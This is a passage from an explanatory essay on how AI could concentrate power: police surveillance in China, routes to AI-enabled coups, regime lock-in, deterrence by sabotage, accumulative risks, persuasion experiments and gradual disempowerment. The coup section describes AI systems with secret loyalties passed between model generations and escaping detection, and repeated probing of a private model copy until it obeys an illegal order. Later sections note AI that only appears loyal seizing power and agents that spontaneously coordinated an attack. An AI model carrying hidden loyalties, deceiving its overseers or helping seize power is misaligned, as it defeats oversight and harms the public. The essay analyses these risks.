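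"AI" is the amount of AI the local police had already bought, and "weather" is the unrest the weather would normally lead to. If the technology suppresses unrest, *b*₃ should be negative. In the basic version, *b*₂ was 0.92 and *b*₃ was −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, to 0.69. Where police had also bought many surveillance cameras, the reduction was more than half.

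Two further tests support the conclusion that police AI caused the difference. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. But the main estimate is imprecise, and in the basic version the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a half. The study also relies on news reports from a country that censors its press, though Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities seldom target reports of local unrest.

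Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers while creating work for people who could interpret its results. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the Chinese state's ability to coerce people, not that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI.

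The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own population can therefore improve the technology and make it easier for other governments to get.

### Military AI that still needs people

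Armed forces also use AI already. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that object-recognition software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People checked the software's suggestions and crews flew the aircraft, and any of them could have refused an order to attack their own parliament.

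Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators must make sure it is used legally, according to Davidson and colleagues. This division of labour is reasonable as long as there are human operators. If robots replaced the operators but still only followed instructions, nobody below the commander could object.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

AGI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. "Humans in the cloud" could do the work of officials, censors, engineers and intelligence analysts, and with good enough robots they could replace soldiers and factory workers too. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize power.

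In the first, leaders openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them. A president might argue, correctly, that the head of state commands the armed forces, so military robots should obey the president. During a crisis, the army might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the president without settling which to obey when the two conflict. If the robots obeyed the president, they could carry out a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience would not stop it if AI could also do the strikers' work.

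AI could in principle be a better check on illegal seizures of power than people are. If developers trained every military robot to refuse illegal orders, a president could not bribe some of them or appeal to their ambition. But it would be hard to decide what counts as illegal during a constitutional crisis, when a court and the president disagree. AI systems may also have less information than a human officer about what is going on, which would make them easier to fool.

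A leader with enough computing power and a private copy of the robots' software could also test different wordings of an illegal order before giving it. A general who kept trying new arguments on a human colonel would be arrested, but tests on a private copy could continue for thousands of attempts. Suppose each wording has only a one in 1,000 chance of persuading the robots. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them give a 99% chance of finding one that works.

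The second route is hidden loyalty. Here an AI system appears to serve the public or the army but secretly works for someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this:

1. AI systems that obey the company's head replace most of its human researchers.
2. The head tells them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models.
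3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. The army buys military systems that later generations have designed.
5. The head activates the loyalty and takes control of those systems.

Researchers can already train models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Detection might improve as deception becomes more sophisticated. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An army might not get such access if a company treated its training data as a trade secret.

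The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the systems that are best at hacking or weapons design. A company's head or a senior official could demand unmonitored access, perhaps on security grounds. They could then use the AI to plan a political campaign, hack into the army's robots or design weapons in secret. They could also combine this route with another by using the AI to help plant hidden loyalties that nobody else's AI can find.

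### Which routes need AGI

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that is better than top human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Such AI would be far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025, but it need not be AGI. The same is true of the systems that worry Carlsmith.

A coup can also succeed without replacing the whole army. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. A small force of robots might be enough if a plotter could also disable the army's communications or convince army officers that the coup had already succeeded.

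Elected leaders can also remove the checks on their power gradually, without using force, and AI could make this easier. Suppose 10% of a country's people oppose the government, 30% of opponents and supporters alike have broken some minor tax rule, and inspectors can check 1% of the population each year. Even if inspectors checked only opponents, they would catch just 3% of them in a year. If AI checked everybody, the government could prosecute 30% of its opponents for genuine offences while ignoring the same offences among its supporters. Existing general-purpose AI could probably do much of this work, so the main obstacles are legal and political.

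| Route | What the AI has to do | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and selective enforcement | Recognise faces, read records and find offences | No |
| Openly loyal AI workforce | Replace soldiers, officials and other workers | Not for a few military units, but yes for a whole state, along with robots |
| Hidden loyalties | Pursue a secret aim for years and pass every test | Probably not, but it needs much more reliable deception than today's AI |
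| Exclusive access | Beat the best humans at hacking, strategy or weapons design | No, though broader abilities would help |

AGI makes more difference to keeping power than to seizing it. After a coup, a leader with 10,000 armed drones would still need people to run the hospitals, power stations and ports. If they stayed at home for a month, the new government might have to negotiate. AI that could do nearly all of the country's work would take away most of their bargaining power, and the leader could even use it to replace the allies who helped with the coup.

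Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes also have an economic reason to care whether those citizens prosper. In some oil-rich countries, the state can fund itself from oil and needs its people less. Davidson and colleagues warn that tax revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect. This would probably happen gradually, as AI took over more of the economy, and it could weaken democracy even if nobody planned a coup.

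### Whether one state could dominate the rest

A government that controlled the most advanced AI might gain power over other countries as well as its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by shutting down their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, called a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation by finding all their submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down any missiles they fired.

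Each of these weapons might come from AI with limited abilities, as in Dafoe's example of better undersea sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues consider superintelligence more dangerous because it could speed up all military research at once. A rival that might find a defence against one new weapon would struggle against ten that arrived in the same year.

A state could also come to dominate without using force if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AI raises its growth to 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. After about 14 years, it would produce 90% of the world's output. It could then outspend all other countries combined on weapons, research and foreign aid. The calculation assumes that the rest of the world fails to adopt the same AI for 14 years, which is a strong assumption for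 a technology that spreads as software.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack an AI project before it could give its owner this much power. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from a race to superintelligence because it expects the others to sabotage its project. A rival has a reason to do so whether the project looks likely to succeed or to escape its developers' control. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

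1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training process, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. The rival openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this describes the present situation, because large data centres are easy to find and nobody can protect them from the fastest missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to say clearly what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They do not expect the standoff to last for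 decades.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also regards deterrence as promising, but lists several problems. Deterrence could lead to military escalation, and it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. It could also become more dangerous if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, because only missile attacks would remain as a threat, and governments would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

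Knowing when to act is also difficult. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may come from software that no satellite can photograph, so spies could easily misjudge it. If a country had three rivals, and each independently had a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the country's AI project had become intolerable, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 27%. Covert sabotage after such a mistake might do little damage, but bombing could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

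### How long a lead would last

The case for dominance by one state, and to some extent the need for deterrence, depends on the leader staying ahead, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If the cost fell in proportion, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later. They also note that only four groups produced the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. Knowledge also spreads when employees change jobs and spies steal secrets, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

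But a lag of a few months would matter more if AI research sped up. In 2025 Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, once AI fully automated AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months as the previous three years had. In that case, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, trailed ChatGPT. The leader could also use its advantage to hold others back by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

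Even a large lead has no effect until somebody decides to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the American government did neither. Those weapons were few and could only destroy things, whereas superintelligence could offer subtler ways to disable a rival's programme. A government might find those easier to justify than killing millions of people.

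If AI progress stays near its present pace, the spread of AI is a strong reason to doubt that one group could dominate for long. It is a much weaker reason if AI research speeds up sharply and the leading group is willing to act within a few months.

### How AGI could make a regime permanent

A ruler who seized power would still face the problem that people die, forget, reinterpret their instructions and change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove these causes of change, so that an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years or more.

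The first is to store the values exactly. Later judges may interpret a written constitution very differently from how its writers intended. But a digital mind could be stored with all its habits of judgement, and later officials could run a copy whenever they were unsure what the founders would have wanted.

The second is to copy the stored values with error correction. Suppose that each bit of data has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping from 0 to 1, or the reverse, every year. A single copy of a one-gigabyte file, which has eight billion bits, would contain about eight million errors after a year. With three copies, a computer can restore each bit to the value that at least two of them share. An error then survives only if two copies fail at the same place:

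chance of an error = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million. With 15 copies and yearly repairs, the chance of any error in the file over a million years would be about one in 20,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so keeping them in different places would help.

The third step is to have AI systems enforce the values. They would not age, and a new copy could replace any that broke down. The institution could regularly compare its enforcers with the stored original and reset any that had drifted. It could also require many copies to approve important decisions, so that one faulty copy could do little harm.

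The fourth is to prevent outsiders from interfering. If a regime ruled only one country, a stronger neighbour could invade and end it. The argument therefore requires either one dominant power or an agreement among the major powers, enforced by the same kind of AI.

AGI matters here because the regime's enforcers have to deal with any problem that might threaten it, even after its founders are dead. The system would also have to be self-sufficient, since human workers who supplied its electricity could bring it down by stopping work. It would not have to be much more intelligent than people, unless it needed superintelligence to become dominant.

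### Why past regimes ended

Past governments have ended for many reasons, and AGI would deal with some of them much better than others.

| Cause | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | The enforcers would survive the ruler and keep the same aims |
| Insiders stage a coup | Ghana, 1981 | AI soldiers might never defect, but somebody could hack them |
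| Soldiers side with protesters | The Philippines, 1986 | The regime would not need human soldiers |
| Foreign armies win a war | Germany, 1945 | Little, unless the regime is stronger than all its enemies |
| Leaders choose reform | The Soviet Union in the late 1980s | AI could block reform, but only if the leaders had given up the power to change its instructions |

A ruler who wants to stay in control would probably want to be able to give the AI new orders, which would also let the ruler change course. Full lock-in requires someone to give up that power deliberately, or to pass it to successors who are certain never to use it.

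To last a very long time, a regime would also need an extremely low risk of ending in any given year. A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of surviving for a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the annual risk below one in a million. Engineers can calculate the risk of copying errors that precisely, but nobody can do the same for all the ways a society might change. An AI-enforced regime that lasted 300 years is much more plausible than one that lasted a million, and it would still be terrible for the ten or so generations who lived under it.

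Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky accepts that lock-in is one of the argument's weak points and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough".

The argument also assumes that developers can give AI exactly the values they choose. Current models sometimes break limits that they can state correctly, and a perfect copy of a flawed system has the same flaws. AI that only appeared loyal might eventually take power from the ruler who relied on it. Even a loyal AI might apply its founder's values strangely in circumstances the founder never imagined. Error correction would preserve the stored mind perfectly without helping it understand the world of the year 3000.

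### Whether AGI could free bureaucracy from human limits

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the view of AI on which most of these scenarios depend. They consider it a category error to treat large language models as agents in the making. They see language models as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, systematically reorganises relationships among people. A person who asks a chatbot a question is indirectly drawing on the many people who wrote the text it learned from. They expect AI to have large but messy effects, and they deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

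Farrell explains part of the reasoning in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the team that cut staff and spending at US agencies in 2025. Accounts that centre on AGI treat bureaucracy as a problem of central coordination, which an intelligent enough machine might solve. Farrell and Shalizi draw instead on two twentieth-century social scientists, Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom. Simon studied how organisations cope when nobody in them can attend to everything. Lindblom described policy as "muddling through", in which groups with different aims make small adjustments to what already exists.

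Replacing officials with AI would leave some of these problems in place. Suppose a ruler has a million AI officials and each sends one sentence a day. At five seconds per sentence, the ruler would need 58 days without sleep to read one day's reports. Other AI systems would have to summarise them, and any summary leaves things out. The ruler would depend on the systems that chose what to leave out, much as past rulers depended on their ministers. Greater intelligence also cannot settle whether a valley should have a dam or a village if the people concerned want different things.

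This objection works well against the idea of an all-knowing state that carries out one person's wishes perfectly, but less well against the fear of coups. Tyrants have stayed in power for decades with corrupt and badly informed officials, because they only had to prevent rebellion, and a ruler with an army of obedient robots could govern very badly without losing control. The claim that language models are not on their way to becoming agents has also become harder to defend since the essay came out in May 2026. Two months later, hundreds of agents divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face among themselves, without anyone telling them to.

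The objection matters more for lock-in. A regime that hopes to last thousands of years has to notice slow changes in its economy, its environment and its own machinery, and respond to problems its founders did not foresee. If its AI officials summarise the world in categories the founders chose, they may miss whatever does not fit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman might reply that the officials could learn new facts and still keep the same values. That would require cleanly separating a mind's knowledge from its values, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

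## Smaller harms that add up

Some researchers think AI could lead to an existential catastrophe through many lesser harms that each seem manageable at the time, as well as through a single obvious event such as a coup, an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. Lesser harms such as fraud, false news stories and software failures are already common, and existing AI contributes to all of them. If such harms can add up to a catastrophe, AI may not need to become much more capable to cause one.

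### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is the main statement of this view. It distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility that one abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe. The usual example is a misaligned superintelligence that takes control of the world's resources. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

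Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen in four steps. A hypothetical lending program illustrates them:

1. Disturbance. An AI system causes a local problem. In this case, a program that approves loans misjudges one kind of borrower.
2. Spread. Connected systems pass the problem on. Other banks use the same program, and pension funds have bought the loans.
3. Amplification. Feedback makes the problem worse. Some funds sell the loans, the price falls, and the fall leads other funds to sell.
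4. Threshold. The whole system suddenly starts to behave differently. Banks stop lending to one another, and healthy companies can't pay their staff.

In the decisive version, one superintelligence causes every disturbance and can reach almost every system. In the accumulative version, many AI systems cause separate disturbances, each of which affects only part of society. Kasirzadeh's most important claim is that society gets worse at correcting itself as the damage builds up. If it didn't, it could deal with each new problem much as it dealt with the last.

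### A catastrophe in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have been getting worse for years:

- Manipulation. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
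- Surveillance and loss of trust. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.
- Economic instability. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
- Violations of rights. AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, and few can find out why.

A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

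Most of these steps are plausible, but the scenario does not explain why the world would never recover. Societies have rebuilt after blackouts, crashes and world wars. Kasirzadeh answers that modern civilisation is far more interconnected than any that collapsed in the past, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But connections between countries also helped the world recover from the pandemic, because laboratories and factories in different places could share the work of making vaccines. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test the theory with models and historical data, and that they do not know which warning signs would show that a threshold was close.

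The AI in this scenario is also fairly advanced. It maintains and improves itself and does creative development, so displaced workers find few new jobs. Systems that could do all this would be much closer to AGI than those of late 2026, so the scenario is weak evidence that today's AI would be enough to cause such harm.

### The flash crash of 2010

Much simpler programs have already caused a cascade. On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of this "flash crash" later that year.

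An investment company had started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on share prices. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the number of trades, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

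The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. Meanwhile, some individual shares had sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. People still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

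All four of Kasirzadeh's steps occurred here because the programs were fast and connected to each other, even though none of them understood anything about the economy. But the damage did not accumulate, because a short pause broke the feedback and the exchanges could undo the worst trades. Other harms can't be undone this way, such as the death of a hospital patient during a blackout or a rumour that people have believed for years.

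### AI as a risk factor

Lesser harms could also matter by making some other disaster more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or reduces people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

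Some invented numbers show how a risk factor works. Suppose a very dangerous pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in a given decade and, if it starts, a 5% chance that people fail to contain it and civilisation never recovers. The total risk is 0.1%. If AI helped spread false stories about vaccines, and this raised the chance of failure to 10%, the total risk would double to 0.2%, even though AI played no part in creating the disease.

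Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes like this from AI that existed in 2022:

- Rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear powers and takes money and attention away from other dangers.
- Social media algorithms spread false claims about diseases and climate change, so fewer people support measures against them.
- Polarised politicians refuse to compromise, so laws on urgent problems fail to pass.
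- Companies and governments that race to build AI neglect safety, and keep doing so until somebody builds AGI.

None of these routes requires AI to be more capable than it already is. But the argument shows only that the routes exist, not how much risk they add. AI might also reduce the risk of the same disasters, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this and do not try to estimate whether AI has made the world more or less safe overall.

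### Social media feeds and political opinion

Both accounts rely heavily on the claim that AI damages public debate. Researchers can test part of this claim with experiments on social media feeds, where narrow AI selects the posts billions of people see, largely by predicting what they will click on or watch.

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election and published it in 2023. They replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' normal feeds with posts in chronological order. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

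In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension with a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users to X's own algorithm or a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a trial of five alternative ranking algorithms on three platforms during the 2024 US election.

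| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram posts shown in order of time | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes or polarisation |
| Hostile political posts on X moved down | 727 | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Hostile political posts on X added | 529 | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party 2.5 degrees colder |
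| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Alternative algorithms on three platforms | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarisation 0.03 standard deviations lower |

The degrees are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled by about two degrees in three years. A change of that size would be large for a week's exposure, but the estimates are imprecise. The true effect of moving hostile posts down could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted. The other effects are small too. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the political range to about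 the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.03 to about the 51st.

The most relevant result for accumulative risk is that switching X's algorithm on had different effects from switching it off. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off. Harms that persist like this after their cause is gone can accumulate. This persistence may also be why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since removing an algorithm does not undo what it has already done.

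However, the group whose views changed may not be typical, because everyone in it had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment, as only about a quarter of participants had. X's algorithm also had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change. Seven weeks is a short time compared with the years many people spend on social media. The experiments show that feeds can influence opinion, but they are far from showing that public debate has broken down.

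### Persuasion by language models

A language model can argue for almost any position and answer a person's objections as they come up, while a feed algorithm can only choose among posts that someone has already written. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive this is by having 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

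The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after people talked to an earlier version, between 36% and 42% of its original effect remained.

The persuasion trials are not directly comparable with the feed experiments, because they measured agreement with a particular statement just after a conversation about it. The feed experiments mostly measured broader attitudes that nobody had tried to change in a single sitting. Participants in the persuasion trials were also paid, whereas many voters would ignore a political campaign's chatbot, and those who answered it might hear from the other side the next day. If a conversation moved someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasted and one voter in ten had such a conversation, average opinion would move by 0.4 points. That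 could still decide a close election, unless a rival campaign did the same.

The models seemed to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it information about the person added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Two rival campaigns could therefore cancel each other's effect on an election and still leave voters believing more false things.

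AI is already better than people at this kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

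The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A campaign can therefore use a system that is far from AGI to persuade people better than humans can.

Making models larger also increases their persuasiveness less than one might expect. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation would add only 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Training a small open-weight model for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the weaker GPT-4o version.

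Language models can do more than feeds because they are more general. The same system can discuss immigration with one person and vaccines with another, in their own languages, and respond to whatever they say. AGI could go further by running a campaign for months, choosing whom to approach and keeping up thousands of apparent friendships. No trial has tested anything like that, so results from conversations of a few minutes are a poor guide to how well it would work.

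### Gradual disempowerment

Persuasion changes what people want from institutions, but people could also lose influence because institutions no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a coup or a power-seeking AI. People control the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a television series that nobody enjoys soon ends.

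If AI does the work instead, people still vote and buy things, but institutions depend on them less. For example, a newspaper might first use AI to write routine reports because it is cheaper. Later, most of its readers get their news from AI assistants, so the paper starts writing for the assistants. Advertisers then pay to influence the assistants, and AI systems design the advertisements. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but after ten years the paper may no longer have much reason to care what its readers think.

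The same process could happen in several parts of society at once, and changes in one part could speed up changes in the others. Companies that employ few people might lobby for laws that suit automated businesses, and media that depend on those companies might support the laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes a different problem from misaligned AI, one that could arise even if every system did exactly what its owner asked and nobody wanted to harm anyone.

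*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this in which AI becomes capable, organisations use it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system causes the outcome, much of the paper's remedy lies in how society introduces AI and provides for people. The last step in this sequence is the least certain, because an economy that could run without workers would produce an enormous amount, and people would go hungry only if its owners and governments let them. Whether they would let that happen is the central issue in gradual disempowerment, since people without bargaining power would depend on the owners' goodwill or on laws that they could no longer easily defend.

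### How much replacement the argument requires

Replacing only some workers with machines may concentrate bargaining power instead of removing it. Suppose an electricity company employs 1,000 people and machines take over the work of 950. If the other 50 do something essential, they can still black out the country by going on strike, so each of them has more power than before, while the 950 have lost theirs. Whether the public still has influence then depends on whether the 50 use their power for everyone or only for themselves.

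For humanity as a whole to become unnecessary, machines would have to do all the essential work and be self-sufficient. *Gradual Disempowerment* sets a similar condition, that competitive machine alternatives to people exist in "almost all societal functions". Systems that together met this condition would amount to AGI, and they would also need robots. In the argument, "incremental" means that AI could reach this point through many small improvements, not that small improvements on today's AI would be enough.

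The full argument therefore needs something very close to AGI, though not superintelligence. A weaker version works with less capable AI, because particular groups can lose influence as soon as machines replace them, even if society still depends on others. An illustrator whose clients all switch to AI has no leverage to negotiate a better fee, even if electricians are still needed. If such groups were large and nobody else defended their interests, democracy could suffer long before people in general became unnecessary.

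### How AGI could help or hurt

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage as well as how fast it occurs. A simple model makes this clearer. Damage starts at zero and changes in each period by

harm − repair

and society collapses if damage reaches 50. Damage cannot fall below zero. The numbers are invented and have no particular unit.

| | Harm per period | Repair per period | Time until collapse |
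|---|---|---|---|
| Without AGI | 5 | 4 | 50 periods |
| With AGI, harm grows more | 15 | 8 | About 7 periods |
| With AGI, repair keeps ahead | 15 | 16 | Never |

AGI triples the harm in both of the last two cases. In the first of these, repair only doubles, so damage builds up seven times as fast as it does without AGI. In the second, repair quadruples, which prevents collapse even though harm occurs three times as fast. The world without AGI also collapses in this example, but more slowly, and it would have been safe if people had reduced harm from 5 to 4.

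AGI could help repair more of the damage by finding and fixing software flaws, detecting fraud, restoring power after an attack or helping a government retrain workers. The same abilities can often be used for both harm and repair. Language models can talk people into conspiracy theories or out of them, and the ranking experiments used algorithms both to measure hostility on social media and to reduce it.

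Harm might grow faster at first. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that human societies have always had conflicting aims and badly designed institutions, and have survived partly because events moved slowly and failures did not spread immediately. AGI would speed up decisions and connect different parts of society more tightly, which would remove much of this margin for error. Repair often depends on courts, elections and public trust, which might not speed up to match.

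The flash crash supports part of this argument, since very fast programs turned one large sale into a crash within minutes. But it also shows that people can build a delay back in. The safeguard that ended the crash was automatic, so it could act as fast as the programs it stopped. Sornette and colleagues offer a theory of why AGI would be destabilising, but no measurements of how much faster harm would grow than repair.

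### Whether societies adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes harms worse but leave out feedback that would reduce them. People notice when their lives get worse, form unions and parties, and demand new rules. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Differences between countries also make a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. For example, the European Union's stronger protection for workers might absorb shocks that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.

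The harm-and-repair model can represent both views. Suppose again that harm is 5 and repair starts at 4. If repair falls by 0.05 for each unit of damage, as Kasirzadeh's claim about weakening resilience implies, collapse comes after about 26 periods instead of 50. If repair rises by 0.05 for each unit of damage, because people react as Jedlička expects, damage levels off at 20 and collapse never comes. So the same harms can lead to very different futures, depending on whether damage makes people respond more or leaves them less able to respond.

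But the reaction that prevents the slow collapse does little against the fast one. If harm is 15, repair starts at 8 and people react just as strongly, damage still reaches 50 after about nine periods, instead of about seven if they do not react. Societies that have adapted well to gradual change might not adapt to AGI in time. Resistance also needs bargaining power. A screenwriters' strike works while studios need screenwriters, so gradual disempowerment could weaken the reaction that Jedlička relies on. The machine-breakers did not stop the spread of power looms even in 1812, when factories still needed many workers.

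The strongest evidence for adaptation is that no society has collapsed because of harms like these, despite many years of online fraud, disinformation and automated trading. This counts against the view that modern societies are so fragile that existing AI will soon destroy them. It is weaker evidence against slow accumulation. In the first case in the table, damage after ten periods is only 10 out of 50, and everything may still seem normal. This also makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can always say that the threshold lies further ahead. Nobody can measure total damage or find the threshold, but researchers can check whether particular harms persist after their causes are gone, as some did on X, and whether institutions are taking longer to recover from each new shock.

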